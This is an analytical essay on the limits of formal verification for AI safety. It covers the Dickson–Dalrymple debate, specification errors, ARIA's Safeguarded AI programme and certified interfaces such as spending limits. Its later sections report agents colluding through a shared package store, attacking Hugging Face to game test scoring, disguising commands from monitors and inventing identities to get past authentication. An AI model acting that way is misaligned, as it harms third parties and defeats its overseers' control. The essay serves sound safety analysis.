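Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the lander's software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the descent or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the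 risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is sound, but it requires a value for ε. An engineer can estimate ε for a motor from records of past faults, but there is much less evidence for estimating it for an agent in situations that nobody has recorded.

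Because people are harder to model than motors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the proof should hold in each case. Suppose an agent emails a manager to ask for approval of a payment. The manager may approve the payment, refuse it or ignore the message, and a verifier can check that in all three cases no money moves without approval.

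Certification works for a rule about payments, but it breaks down for a rule against causing harm, because a reader could respond to almost any email by doing something harmful. If the model includes every possible response, almost no email passes. If it leaves out the unlikely ones, the proof depends on an assumption about how people will behave. The method is therefore much better suited to rules about the agent's own actions than to rules that depend on what other people do next.

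They also reply that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such an AI is possible, then accurate models must be possible too. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the agent might follow. The attacker's knowledge may also be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit.

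They also argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Both sides accept that the assumptions may be false. Writing them down makes them easier to check, as with the car's braking limit in an earlier section, but not more accurate.

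An agent that only writes code seems easier to certify if it affects only computers its owner controls, because their state consists of exact, known values. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. The prover does not have the server's code, so its model cannot show the damage.

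### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers can use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a capable agent that optimises for few complaints may find ways to prevent people from complaining. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

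One answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can define exactly when a network has recognised a pedestrian correctly. This helps when the unwanted outcome is physical and easy to recognise, but less when it is bad advice or manipulation.

The dispute over synthetic DNA shows that the choice of specification affects both how feasible a proof is and how much protection it offers. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A critic of his post replies that the proposal was only for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both versions. It lists the narrow one among its easier examples, but it also includes a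 passage, quoted by Dickson, about keeping the risk of harmful applications below a set limit. His objection defeats the broad version. The narrow one only requires comparing sequences with a list, so it offers no protection against a new pathogen that isn't listed.

Even a clear requirement can go wrong when someone translates it into formal language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification did not require the output to contain the same items as the input.

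Language models have often made such mistakes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1 per cent were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. These figures are weak evidence about current models, because they come from a single benchmark and from models that are now old. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

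Amster and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the related task of judging whether a formal statement matches a requirement in English. Averaged over matching and mismatched pairs, it was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the formal language. Their tool, claimcheck, raised this to between 88 and 93 per cent. In claimcheck, one model translates the formal statement back into English without access to the requirement, so that the intended meaning cannot influence the translation. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement.

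The benchmark included 182 deliberately mismatched pairs for programs in the language Dafny, and all 182 programs passed Dafny's verifier. claimcheck detected 94.5 per cent of the mismatches. If an AI wrote 1,000 specifications and 100 were wrong in similar ways, a checker with that detection rate would miss five or six of them. The requirements also came from textbook programs and mathematics competitions, where the intended meaning is clear. "Do not harm anyone" has no comparably clear meaning to check against, and even a perfect translation would still omit whatever the original requirement left out.

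### What AI provers change

In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. That forecast was too cautious, since by late 2026 AI systems had written machine-checked proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

This greatly weakens the old objection that formal proof takes too much expert labour. It also matters little whether the AI that writes a proof is trustworthy, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check the proof. Omohundro adds that engineers can design software so that a proof exists for AI to find, which means nobody needs to verify arbitrary software.

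Neural networks trained for general ability were not designed this way, and Hatfield-Dodds considers them far too large to verify. A better prover may not help, because the statement it has to prove may be false. The adaptive attacks in the previous section drew harmful text from every model tested, even with a filter in place, so no prover could show that those models never produce it. A property that does hold may depend on the combined effect of billions of learned numbers and have no short proof.

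AI provers do even less for the world model and the specification. Mathematicians had stated the famous open problems precisely before any AI worked on them, but a safety requirement starts out vague, and most of the effort goes into making it exact. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but expected no major help with modelling and specification before superintelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more, suggesting that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. The tool claimcheck is an early example.

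However, no program can confirm that a specification expresses what people want, so if an untrustworthy AI writes the specification, people have to find any flaws themselves.

### How ARIA changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs before they take effect.

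ARIA has since given up that plan. In her *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, written after she became director, Nora Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) had already reported Dalrymple's view that many of the capabilities it planned to fund would soon arrive by default.

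According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now has £59 million in backing and focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a further call for projects, in which a separate team will attack each verified system. This is sensible because a proof can rest on many assumptions. The programme ends in late 2027.

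ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change does not refute the original theory. But the programme no longer plans to demonstrate its original gatekeeper. Ammann also agrees with the critics about where the remaining difficulty lies. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

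### An easy case: a spending limit

Suppose an agent may spend at most B pounds, and a payment gateway keeps a running total s of what it has approved so far. When the agent requests a payment of a, the gateway approves it only if

a ≥ 0 and s + a ≤ B,

and then adds a to s. The remaining budget, h = B − s, is a barrier function. It starts at B, a refusal leaves it unchanged, and an approval leaves it at zero or above. By induction, the agent can never exceed the limit, however large its network is and whatever it intends.

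The world model here is a single number that the gateway itself controls, so most of the objections above do not apply. An AI prover could also show that the gateway's actual code follows the rule. The engineer still has to get several details right:

- If the gateway accepted negative amounts, a "payment" of −£50 would raise the agent's budget by £50.
- With a limit of £100, two simultaneous requests for £60 could both pass if the gateway checked each against an unspent budget. It has to finish one before it starts the next.
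- A subscription at £20 a month passes as £20 but costs £240 over a year.
- If the agent can find a second bank card, the proof remains valid and the limit means nothing.
- If a company runs 1,200 agents with a limit of £100 each, they can spend £120,000 together.

The rule also permits every bad purchase under the limit. Dantas and colleagues describe a related problem they call the verifier tax. In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a filter blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents found other unsafe ones, such as making up user identities to get past authentication.

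A filter doesn't always make an agent less useful. Dantas and colleagues also report on Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is writing its next tool call. It steers the model to a permitted call instead of just rejecting a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance, measured only against the rules that had been written down, rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the score for useful task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

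### A hard case: the break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

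A rule against harming other companies would have been very hard to certify because the verifier would have needed a model of Hugging Face's software that included flaws its owners had not found. This is the same problem as the unknown database bug, on a larger scale. One step of the attack was uploading datasets, which users of the platform do every day.

A rule about confinement would have been more realistic. It needs no definition of harm and no model of Hugging Face. In general terms, it would have had two parts: no agent can affect what another agent observes, and nothing leaves the test environment except to approved destinations in an approved form. If Oᵢ is everything agent i observes, aᵢ is what it does, and b and b′ are any two ways the other agents might behave, the part about isolation is

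Oᵢ(aᵢ, b) = Oᵢ(aᵢ, b′).

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. OpenAI already intended the agents to be isolated, so it could have written the rule without foreseeing this attack.

A proof that the agents were isolated would have had to cover every component they shared. The agents discovered one another through an internal store from which they all fetched software packages. An engineer who modelled only the network links between their machines might have produced a valid proof of isolation even though messages were passing through the store. If the model had included the store and its cache, a search for counterexamples could have exposed the channel before the test began. Preventing agents from changing the store's contents would have closed that channel. Even then, agents might signal to one another by slowing down shared hardware, which a proof about the store's contents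 would not cover.

A monitor would also have needed records that the agents could not alter. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some commands as others, though only on a small scale. These agents were falsifying the measurements a monitor would have relied on, whereas sensor errors in a physical machine are usually accidental.

Finally, the system needs a fallback for when an agent breaks the rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An automatic halt after any unapproved message would have been a reasonable fallback, because a software test, unlike a moving car, can usually stop safely. OpenAI's technical report lists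 confined execution and tighter network and access protections among its planned remedies. These measures restrict what agents can reach, regardless of the agents' goals.

### Certifying the interface around an uncertified agent

The spending limit and the confinement rule, like a safety filter, leave the agent itself unverified. Engineers verify only a small, conventional piece of software between the agent and the world.

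The two sides are closer on this middle position than the titles of their papers suggest. When a commenter asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was focused on using software without security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. Dickson recommends continuing to verify the software that runs power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified tools, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence do not ask for a proof of good behaviour either. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because our understanding of how the world works may be wrong.

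As practical evidence for verified software of this kind, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which components such as seL4, a formally verified operating system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Engineers wrote the proofs for these components largely by hand, and the effort grew steeply with the size of the system. That effort is the obstacle that AI provers are best placed to remove.

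The guarantee gets weaker as the interface allows more kinds of output. A payment gateway passes only amounts and recipients, which a short rule can cover. An email can contain anything, and whether it does harm depends on who reads it. A developer can forbid email, but then the agent can't do much of the work people want from it.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. A gateway can prevent this by adding one fact to its state, whether the agent has read a customer record, and requiring a person to approve any email after that. But somebody has to think of each dangerous combination first, which is hard because twenty permissions form 190 pairs and some harms take three or more steps.

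A certified interface also constrains only the agents behind it. One commenter told Omohundro that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge, and answered that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. That would take the kind of international agreement that ARIA has stopped counting on. Dickson raises a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a person using a chatbot over the internet receives a proof that it is safe but cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system at the other end. Someone would have to inspect the machines continually.
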